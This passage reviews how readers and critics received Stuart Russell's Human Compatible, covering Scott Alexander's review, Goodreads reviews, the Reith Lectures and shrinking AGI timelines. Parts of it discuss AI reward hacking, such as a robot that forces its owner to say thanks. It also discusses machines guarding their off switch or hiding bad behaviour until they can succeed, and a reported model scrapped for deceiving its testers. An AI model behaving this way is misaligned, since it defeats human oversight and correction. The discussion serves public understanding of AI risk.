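According to Alexander, Russell starts with problems that readers know from the news, such as Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars. He shows that these systems already have the King Midas problem, because they optimise one quantity that is easy to describe, and then argues that superintelligent systems will have it too. Alexander thinks journalists have already convinced readers that AI is dangerous, so Russell only has to add that future AI will be the same "but even more".

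Alexander imagines his mother reading the book and nodding along without ever sitting bolt upright. He means this as praise, but he also jokes that if aliens landed on the White House lawn, Russell could report it in a way that made people agree it was interesting and then turn to the sports page. A calm book can persuade readers that a claim is true without making them feel that it matters, which would be a poor result for a warning about human extinction. Readers can also stop at the familiar part, much as Jim Hahn did in Library Journal when he called the chapter on misuse the keystone.

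Alexander's mother is a hypothetical reader, and his own reaction is little evidence of how the general public would respond. He admits as much, explaining that he came to the subject through transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, while Russell came to it through cautious scientists. Alexander suspects that Russell may be setting out the reasoning that convinced him, rather than showing special skill at persuasion.

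He also values the book apart from its contents, as "crystallized proof" that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about. Bostrom's book had served as such proof before, but Bostrom is a philosopher, while Russell wrote the leading AI textbook. Alexander half-jokingly cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, though Russell was 58.

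One scientist's book is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. In Alexander's favorite chapter, Russell answers his critics, who include many well-known AI researchers. The paperback's endorsements from Pearl and Bengio are better evidence, since they show that at least two other leading scientists took the danger seriously. They show that the worry had become respectable, but not that most of the field shared it. Clarke's law applies only to whether superintelligence is possible, which is the easier half of Russell's case.

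Alexander says that Russell's case is easier to defend than Bostrom's. Russell argues only that if technology keeps advancing, machines will eventually become smarter than people, and that this is worth worrying about. He doesn't assume that machines will improve explosively or attack people with swarms of tiny robots.

### Did Russell overstate the present harms?

Alexander becomes uneasy in the last part of *Book Review*, which covers the chapter on misuse. He parodies the chapter as a series of terrifying announcements in capital letters, each interrupted by a quiet admission that studies don't quite support it. He says only careful readers will notice that Russell knows most of the objections.

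Alexander's first example is deepfakes. The Brookings Institution had suggested that a deepfake could start a nuclear war if commanders believed a fake video of the president ordering a strike. Alexander asks why they would be more likely to believe a video than a forged memo. By early 2020 deepfakes had been around for a couple of years, and he thought they had done nothing worse than help a few teenagers make pornography. This gives too little weight to the people whose faces appear in it. One reader, alexvy86, replied that a memo is a weak comparison, and imagined someone impersonating the president on a live video call. Another, 10240, expected people to stop trusting video once they knew how easy it was to fake, as they had with photographs.

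Alexander says the most popular examples of algorithmic bias come from asking a program to meet several definitions of fairness that nothing can meet at once. The problem is real, and an invented example shows how it arises. A program labels some prisoners as likely to reoffend. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 100 | 100 |
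| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless prisoners labelled wrongly | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, the label is right 80% of the time and the program finds 80% of the people who will reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by those two standards. But a harmless prisoner in group A is four times as likely to get the label as one in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the label is sometimes wrong, neither a program nor a human judge can find any reoffenders and also make all three figures equal.

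But a reader called CyberByte pointed out that the data can be biased too, and that calculating fairness from the same data won't reveal the bias. For example, if the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same behaviour, the figure of 50 is too high, and every percentage based on it is wrong. Alexander also says he has never seen anyone show that algorithms are more biased than people in general. Another reader, zzzzort, replied that the worry is about scale, because an algorithm lets a few people apply their biases to far more cases.

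Job loss is another of Alexander's examples. He says the evidence so far suggests that automation isn't destroying jobs. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it already has. But in the passage TechTalks quotes, Russell forecasts that machines could do essentially all routine work more cheaply "within the next few decades", and employment figures from before 2020 can't refute that forecast.

He also doubts that social media makes people extreme. He cites a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism, and others suggesting that YouTube's recommendations may even make viewers more moderate. He admits that the YouTube studies left out the site's older algorithms, which some people thought were much worse. In the comments, betaveros raised a more serious problem. The researchers had looked only at recommendations for people who weren't logged in, so they couldn't show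 what happens when the system has learned a person's history.

Some of these doubts matter much more to Russell's main argument than others. Someone who makes a deepfake gets the video they wanted, and an employer who replaces a clerk with a machine gets cheaper work, so if Russell overstated both dangers, he was wrong about current affairs, but that doesn't affect his argument about misspecified objectives. Bias sometimes does come from a misspecified objective. A program that predicts arrests, because police record arrests, has the wrong objective if people care about crimes.

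Social media matters most because it is the example Russell and TechTalks both use to argue from existing machines to future ones. Russell has admitted that outsiders lack the data to prove how much harm social media systems do. Without the claim about extremism, his argument would lose its most alarming illustration, but it could still hold, since it requires only a case in which a system gained clicks by doing something its users wouldn't have wanted.

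### Crying wolf

Alexander worries more about the field's reputation. Some people reject warnings about global warming because they believe that climate scientists once warned of global cooling. He thinks they are wrong, since few scientists ever did. But he wonders whether people in 2040 will dismiss AI researchers in the same way for having panicked about deepfakes, and whether they "might actually have a point this time". People could then reject the far-fetched prediction of superintelligence because of mistakes in the ordinary ones. He accepts that this sounds backwards, but a claim about the distant future can be easier to defend than a modest claim about the present that the evidence already contradicts.

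He then mostly dismisses this worry, arguing that society doesn't punish people for being wrong and citing those who insisted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that Russell's approach is probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", though it still gives him a feeling of "ick".

Some of his own readers distrusted new warnings because earlier ones had failed, which he had said people don't do. DavidFriedman recalled that experts around 1970 had confidently predicted mass famine, and took their failure as a reason not to treat confident warnings about climate change as good evidence. Deiseach wrote that people old enough to remember scares about overpopulation and oil are probably "gun-shy". Commenters on one blog don't represent the public, but their responses suggest that false alarms can make people trust later experts somewhat less.

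Zack M. Davis told Alexander to listen to the "ick". Alexander had been thinking about honesty as a way of keeping other people's trust. Davis replied that honesty also matters because readers need accurate information. If writers report the evidence and arguments that actually convinced them, readers can combine these with everything else they know and decide for themselves. He used the example of a charity claim Alexander had mentioned, that $3,000 can save a life. If the figure is wrong, people will spend a lot of money because of a falsehood, whether or not anyone's reputation suffers.

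Davis's argument is stronger than Alexander's because it holds even if the public forgets every failed prediction. A reader who overestimates the danger of deepfakes may still vote, give money or choose a career on that basis.

It is less clear that Russell broke Davis's rule. He was already worried about superintelligence in 2013, several years before deepfakes appeared, so they can't have convinced him. But he discusses them in a chapter about people misusing AI, not as his reason for fearing superintelligence. If Alexander is right that the book retraces Russell's own reasoning, the central argument follows Davis's rule quite well, and only the tone of that chapter needs correcting.

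CyberByte thought that Russell's attention to present harms would help the reputation of AI safety. Many AI researchers already respected AI ethics, which deals with bias, privacy and similar problems, and a common complaint was that AI safety distracted from them. Dihal made much the same complaint in *Physics Today* two days after Alexander's review. CyberByte argued that if Russell could show that one person can care about both, researchers almost anywhere could work on safety under the name of ethics. A neuroscientist with the username inhibition-stabilized added that both fields want algorithms to behave as people would like. Russell can appeal to this shared interest by discussing real harms, without exaggerating them.

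### What a recommendation system has in common with a superintelligence

Alexander's phrase "but even more" covers several changes, some of which add more danger than others. The table compares a recommendation system from around 2020 with a superintelligence still built on the standard model.

| Feature | Recommendation system | Superintelligence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective leaves out things people value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
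| Finds methods its designers didn't plan | Yes, by trial and error | Yes, by planning as well | Yes, in a stronger form |
| Range of actions | Chooses what to show | Almost anything a person could arrange | No |
| Knows that people can switch it off | No | Yes | No |
| Main obstacle to correcting it | The company's profits | Profits, and possibly the machine | Partly |

The second row can be surprising because it involves software changing people's political views without understanding politics. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the posts she sees. If the system shows her 100 posts that are more extreme, she clicks on only 20% of them, but her views shift and she then clicks on 60% of what she sees.

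Across 1,000 posts, leaving her views unchanged earns 300 clicks. Changing them earns 20 clicks from the first 100 posts and 540 from the other 900, a total of 560. If the company tries many versions of its software and keeps whichever gets the most clicks over several months, it will end up with one that changes people's views. Nobody has to intend this, and the software needs no concept of an opinion.

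The result depends on how many future posts count toward the score. Over the first 100 posts, changing her views gets 20 clicks and leaving them alone gets 30. The two methods break even at about 133 posts. A system that maximizes only the next click therefore gains nothing by changing anyone's views, although it could still do so by accident. One difference between a weak system and a dangerous one is how far into the future its objective extends.

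Alexander gives an example of a fault that stays hidden until the machine is strong enough. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". The best a weak robot can do is take out the rubbish and wait for her thanks. A stronger one could hold her at gunpoint and make her say it a million times. Deiseach suggested that a really smart robot would just record her saying it and play it back. The objective is the same each time, so a weak machine's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Russell would have the machine treat her thanks as a clue to what she wants, so forcing her to say it would achieve nothing.

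Another reader, viVI_IViv, found the example reassuring because a machine that can cheat this way has little need to take over the world. In reply, jaimeastorga2000 argued that it would still try to make sure nobody ever turned its reward off, and might kill everyone to be certain. Which of them is right depends partly on how far ahead the machine plans. If it counts future rewards, it has a reason to guard the recording, whereas a robot that counts only immediate reward can play its recording and do nothing else.

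Some readers doubted that such machines would have goals at all. A reader called michaelg saw AI as a growing collection of powerful tools, which would acquire goals only if somebody deliberately put them in, and he saw no reason to do that. Another reader, phi, asked how anyone could build a program to trade shares without giving it something like the goal of maximising earnings. Recommendation systems support phi's point, since companies gave them the goal of getting clicks in order to make money. But a goal is much less dangerous in a program with a narrow view of the world. For example, a trading program that knows only about prices and orders can't bribe a minister to increase its earnings.

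The comparison is weakest in the fourth and fifth rows of the table. A reader called bagel, who builds robots for a living, pointed out that engineers do switch off algorithms they don't like. Another reader, jgaln, replied that this is easy because existing machines are no smarter than people and don't care whether they stay on. But jgaln added that it is hard to restrict a profitable product for safety, and that nobody limits cars to 30 kilometres an hour. Social media is difficult to fix for a similar reason. It is good evidence that people will leave a harmful system running when it is profitable, but no evidence that a machine would defend its own off switch. Russell needs the coffee robot example to support that second claim.

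If the dangerous features do appear only in stronger machines, it matters a great deal whether they appear gradually. Loriot, another of Alexander's readers, expected them to, arguing that developers keep adjusting their systems, so if advanced AI tended to hack everything it could, earlier versions would already have tried and failed. The commenter 10240 agreed that this was probable but was not reassured, because a machine might correctly judge that it would fail and wait until it could succeed. Developers might also notice some small misbehaviour and not take it seriously enough.

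A case from 2026 gives some support to both. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell's response was "I think it's about time." As Loriot predicted, the developer saw a warning and acted on it. But deception would also help a machine pass such tests, so catching one deceptive model doesn't show how many OpenAI would miss. The scrapped model gives the TechTalks argument a much closer starting point than the software that chose people's videos in 2020, which couldn't deceive its testers because it couldn't recognize that it was being tested.

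## Ordinary readers, and readings of the book since 2021

On 10 July 2026, *Human Compatible* had 5,121 ratings on Goodreads, a site where members score and discuss books. The average was about 4.04 out of five. About 76% of the ratings were four or five stars, and fewer than 4% were one or two. The book had 4,953 ratings on 23 January, so members had since added about one a day, a little under half the average rate since publication.

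A star rating doesn't show whether a reader believed Russell's warning. In his blog post *Human Compatible by Stuart Russell*, Clark (2020) called the book a must-read and admired its level-headedness, but leaned towards Steven Pinker's view that superintelligence is less likely and easier to manage than many suggest. Written reviews are more informative, and 605 Goodreads members had left one by July 2026.

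### Thirty reviews on Goodreads

The July page showed 30 of those reviews. Seventeen focus on superintelligence or on how to control very capable machines, three on present harms, and ten on neither. Most of the ten are a line or two of praise, or complaints about the style. Several of the others are hard to classify. Matt's review, for example, is among the 17 because it compares giving an AI a goal to asking a djinn for a wish, though it never mentions superintelligence. Reclassifying the doubtful cases could change the totals by three or four, but superintelligence would still be well ahead of present harms.

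The count is poor evidence of what the general public thought. These readers picked up a book with "the problem of control" in its subtitle and cared enough to write about it, and the 30 reviews counted are the ones Goodreads displayed first. At least six reviewers mention another book about superintelligence or existential risk, so they were not new to the subject.

Only two of the 30, Alex Railean and Andreas, mention the gorilla problem, and only Railean also mentions King Midas. Railean rejects the gorilla comparison because gorillas didn't produce humans. Russell would accept that difference, but it helps only people who design their machines well. Railean is better on Midas, noting that by the time people realise they set the wrong goal, the machine is already pursuing it and the process may not be reversible.

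Two of the most prominent reviews use aliens instead. Jen quotes the book's joke email exchange, in which a superior civilisation announces that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. Manny imagines the panic if an alien fleet were on its way, then adds that "we are proposing to build those aliens and install them in every home". Like the gorilla problem, the alien comparison makes people the weaker party. Manny's addition also deals with Railean's complaint, because in his version humans build the stronger party.

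Max explains the danger of a wrong objective with two of Russell's other examples, which follow the same logic as the story of the cat but have human victims. A machine told to slow climate change turns the sky orange because its instructions didn't mention that people prefer a blue one. A machine told to cure cancer gives people tumours to test its drugs quickly.

The reviews also give some evidence on Scott Alexander's question of whether such a calm book could alarm anyone. Jessy agreed with Alexander that Russell had made a subject that usually sounds "far-fetched and crazy" seem practical. Manny also noticed the calm tone, but ended up asking how humanity's existence had come to depend on quickly solving philosophical problems. Liina found the book so depressing that she could read it only in small doses, though she was upset partly by the pursuit of ever greater efficiency.

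Alexander had thought that familiar problems would make readers more open to the strange ones. They had the opposite effect on Cav, who gave the book one star. Already bored, he stopped about halfway through, after hearing Russell explain that programmers may need to correct algorithms for bias. Cav is only one reader, but his reaction shows that discussing present harms can put some readers off as well as reassure others.

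Many readers who accepted the danger Russell describes doubted his solution. Manny wondered whether a method that works for one robot and one owner would work for billions of people who want different things. Sabin thought reaching the solution might take anywhere from a few to a couple of hundred doctoral dissertations. Max thought it naive to expect every developer to adopt Russell's design, since a single rogue system could "wreak havoc". Max's objection is the hardest for Russell to answer, because it would apply even if the design worked perfectly.

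### An antidote, or a reason to stop

Two readers on other sites drew almost opposite lessons from the book. A member of NetGalley, which gives early copies to reviewers, librarians and booksellers, found parts of the book too difficult but called it "a great counterpoint (or antidote)" to fears of a Terminator-style takeover. On StoryGraph, a rival to Goodreads, tigercub58 gave it four stars and called it a worrying account of why people shouldn't try to develop general-purpose AI at all.

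The NetGalley reader is right that Russell rejects the killer robots of films, and his proposal for keeping control could reasonably comfort someone. But "antidote" suggests that he thinks takeover is unlikely, when he argues that it is the probable result of building superintelligent machines the way AI is built now. Readers who remembered only the reassurance would have little reason to want the change he proposes.

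tigercub58 took the danger seriously and rejected Russell's conclusion. Russell opposes ending AI research because it would mean giving up what TechTalks quotes him calling "a golden opportunity to improve the human condition", and because he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban. tigercub58 replied that the book had raised too many "what ifs" for its hopeful ending to be credible. The argument has some force. The more fully Russell describes the difficulties of learning what people want, the less a reader may trust him to overcome them.

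Other readers on these sites barely touched on the danger. Two members of NetGalley's British site treated the book as an introduction to AI and its ethics, and neither mentioned a takeover. One didn't know whether Russell's ideas could become part of future AI, but thought that this "doesn't necessarily seem like the point". It matters a great deal to Russell, whose case for optimism depends on it. The book mentions machine consciousness only to say that it makes no difference to what a machine can do, but simont24, on StoryGraph, thought the book never mentioned it and was surprised. omikun, who wrote the harshest StoryGraph review, dismissed Russell as "another philosopher talking about AI".

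Bloggers tended to engage more closely with the argument. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, used the King Midas problem to criticise Russell's own proposal. He also questioned whether the standard model is really standard, writing that few researchers defend it and that it may just be a simple way to think about goals in the abstract. But a company can use the model without defending it, for example by building a system to maximise clicks.

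### The Reith Lectures

In late 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series for a general audience, and journalists returned to his argument. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) was sympathetic to him but sceptical about superintelligence. The essayist, who attended the first lecture, thought Russell had avoided both blind optimism and doom-mongering. The essayist also quoted Russell's warning that a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective would create "a conflict that we are bound to lose", then asked whether it would.

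The essayist repeated the common-sense objection, citing Pinker, and also objected that Russell talks about general-purpose AI as if its designers could include some human abilities and leave out others, when no known mind works like that. The essayist argued that a machine with the full range of human abilities might also need feelings, empathy and perhaps consciousness, and asked why anyone would want one machine that could design bridges, cook for a hundred guests and teach children to read, when separate tools would do.

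The question about separate tools is less persuasive now. ChatGPT appeared less than a year later, and companies found that a single model could draft letters, write software and tutor students, which was often more convenient than building a tool for each job. The doubt about minds is harder to settle. These systems became much more general without anyone establishing that they feel anything, which counts against the idea that generality needs feeling. But they still can't do everything people can.

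The essay also contains one of the best illustrations of the King Midas problem in any response to Russell, though it doesn't use the name. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan imagined telling a machine to sell more fertility treatment. The machine might discover that it could do so by encouraging people to delay having children, so that more would eventually need help. Rahwan said a person would have to be "very villainous" to think of this, but the machine's builders might not know it was happening. The example is stronger than the paperclip machine because it requires no godlike powers, and the harm would build up slowly and could look like an ordinary social trend.

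The essayist was more worried about nearer dangers, including courts that use AI to evaluate and propose judgments, very fast automated trading and autonomous weapons. Russell had encouraged this emphasis by making weapons a subject of his lectures. The essayist also called it "historically illiterate" to expect AI to lead simply to mass unemployment or total leisure, because cars and computers had changed whole societies instead of merely replacing older tools.

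### Gorillas and Midas after ChatGPT

Air Mail, a digital magazine, later wrote that "no one much listened" to Russell until ChatGPT arrived, after which everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping heard his warnings. This exaggerates the change, since major newspapers had already reviewed the book and the BBC had given him its best-known lecture series. But many people who praised him in 2019 didn't say whether they believed him. Russell told Freethink, in *How to stop runaway AI*, that the new tools didn't necessarily pose a significant threat but had helped the public imagine what more capable machines could do.

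Some Goodreads members also read the book differently after ChatGPT. Laurence, who reviewed it in Dutch in 2024, learned most from the chapter added in 2023, which explained that the models then attracting attention were not the kind Russell had in mind in 2019. Laurence thought them even less predictable, though not superintelligent. Laurence also complained that companies must test medicines before selling them but can release AI whenever they like, and finished the book with little hope that things would end well. Three months later, Camelia Rose concluded, "So, don't panic yet," citing a talk in which Russell said that the new models were a step closer to true AI but hadn't reached it.

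The gorilla problem had become a selling point by December 2025, when The Diary Of A CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* listed it first among the things Russell would explain. Writers could already expect some of their audience to recognise the image, and a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate used it without explaining it.

The gorilla comparison was less securely linked to Russell. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, credited it to the preface of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This is fair, because Bostrom published it two years before Russell's Scientific American essay. But Cocke imagined humans deciding to annihilate gorillas, which makes the danger sound like a deliberate attack. Russell's argument also covers cases where people destroy gorillas' forests without thinking about the gorillas at all.

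The King Midas problem changed more, as in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from the AI researcher Toby Walsh's book *God AI* that Live Science published on 5 December 2026. The site's summary describes a poorly thought-out *prompt* that leads an advanced AI to disaster. A prompt comes from the user, whereas in Russell's book the fault usually lies with designers who build a fixed objective into the machine. These faults need different remedies. Users can learn to write better prompts, or the system can ask them what they mean, but neither would help much if the company had trained the system to pursue the wrong thing.

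Russell still applies the King Midas legend to the machine's basic design. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), an account of his October 2026 interview with The Information, reports that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers impossible. He said the standard model had worked well in laboratories, where a robot might only have to go to the lift, greet a visitor and bring the visitor back, and people could foresee nearly everything it might do. The King Midas problem becomes serious when a system operates in the outside world and can do far more. He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called for compulsory government certification before release, like that for passenger aircraft.

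### From 80 years to a few

The early reviewers wrote as though superintelligence was a long way off. Poole wrote in the Spectator that Russell's guess was around 80 years. Max reported the same number on Goodreads, but added that Russell gave it only when forced to guess and thought a breakthrough could bring superintelligence much sooner. TechTalks put it at least half a century away, and exaggerated in attributing that estimate to virtually all the field's leading figures. Manny described expert estimates in 2020 as ranging from five to fifty years.

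Forecast timelines were much shorter in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported the view of Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do.

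| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Superintelligence | About 80 years away, or around 2099 |
| TechTalks, 2020 | Artificial general intelligence | 2070 or later |
| Experts, 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
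| Legg, 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |

The milestones differ in difficulty. Legg's system only has to match a typical person, while the institute's has to beat excellent lawyers, programmers and accountants at their own jobs. Superintelligence is harder to reach than either, so someone could expect Minimal AGI in 2027 and superintelligence decades later without contradiction.

The figures also measure different things. Legg gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, while the institute's medians assume that the milestone will arrive this century. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and half of that probability falls before 2050. The expert then gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so a median of 2050 doesn't mean the expert thinks it will probably arrive by then.

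Even with these differences, the estimates have changed a lot since the first reviews. TechTalks' estimate and the institute's are probably the most comparable, since both concern broad human-level ability. The estimated wait fell from at least 50 years in 2020 to 24 years in 2026, and the passage of time accounts for only six years of that drop.

Shorter forecasts for superintelligence most weaken the arguments for waiting. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars depended on superintelligence being remote, as did much of the reassurance in Spindel's review of Mitchell's book. Vernon thought machines were unlikely to become more intelligent than people this century, but his main objections, about who would build such machines and what people would lose, don't depend on the date. Dihal's claim that climate change and war posed greater risks is harder to defend if superintelligence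 is close, but her complaint that algorithmic injustice deserved more attention is unaffected.

Leslie doubts that a machine could be intelligent and still suffocate everyone, and McCluskey doubts that designers could make a machine treat its first guess as a guess. Neither doubt depends on when advanced AI arrives, and neither do the questions about whose preferences a machine should serve. An early arrival makes these problems more urgent but no easier. If rebuilding AI takes 30 years, people preparing for 2099 could start in 2069, but people preparing for 2050 should have started in 2020. Max's worry that developers won't all adopt Russell's design also becomes more serious, because developers in a hurry are less likely to replace their field's foundations.

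Later evidence is most mixed on Hanson's advice to save resources and wait. If he meant waiting several decades, the 2026 forecasts suggest that would have been a mistake. But the added chapter that Laurence read supports Hanson's view that people knew too little about future AI, since even Russell had not foreseen which kind of machine would come next.
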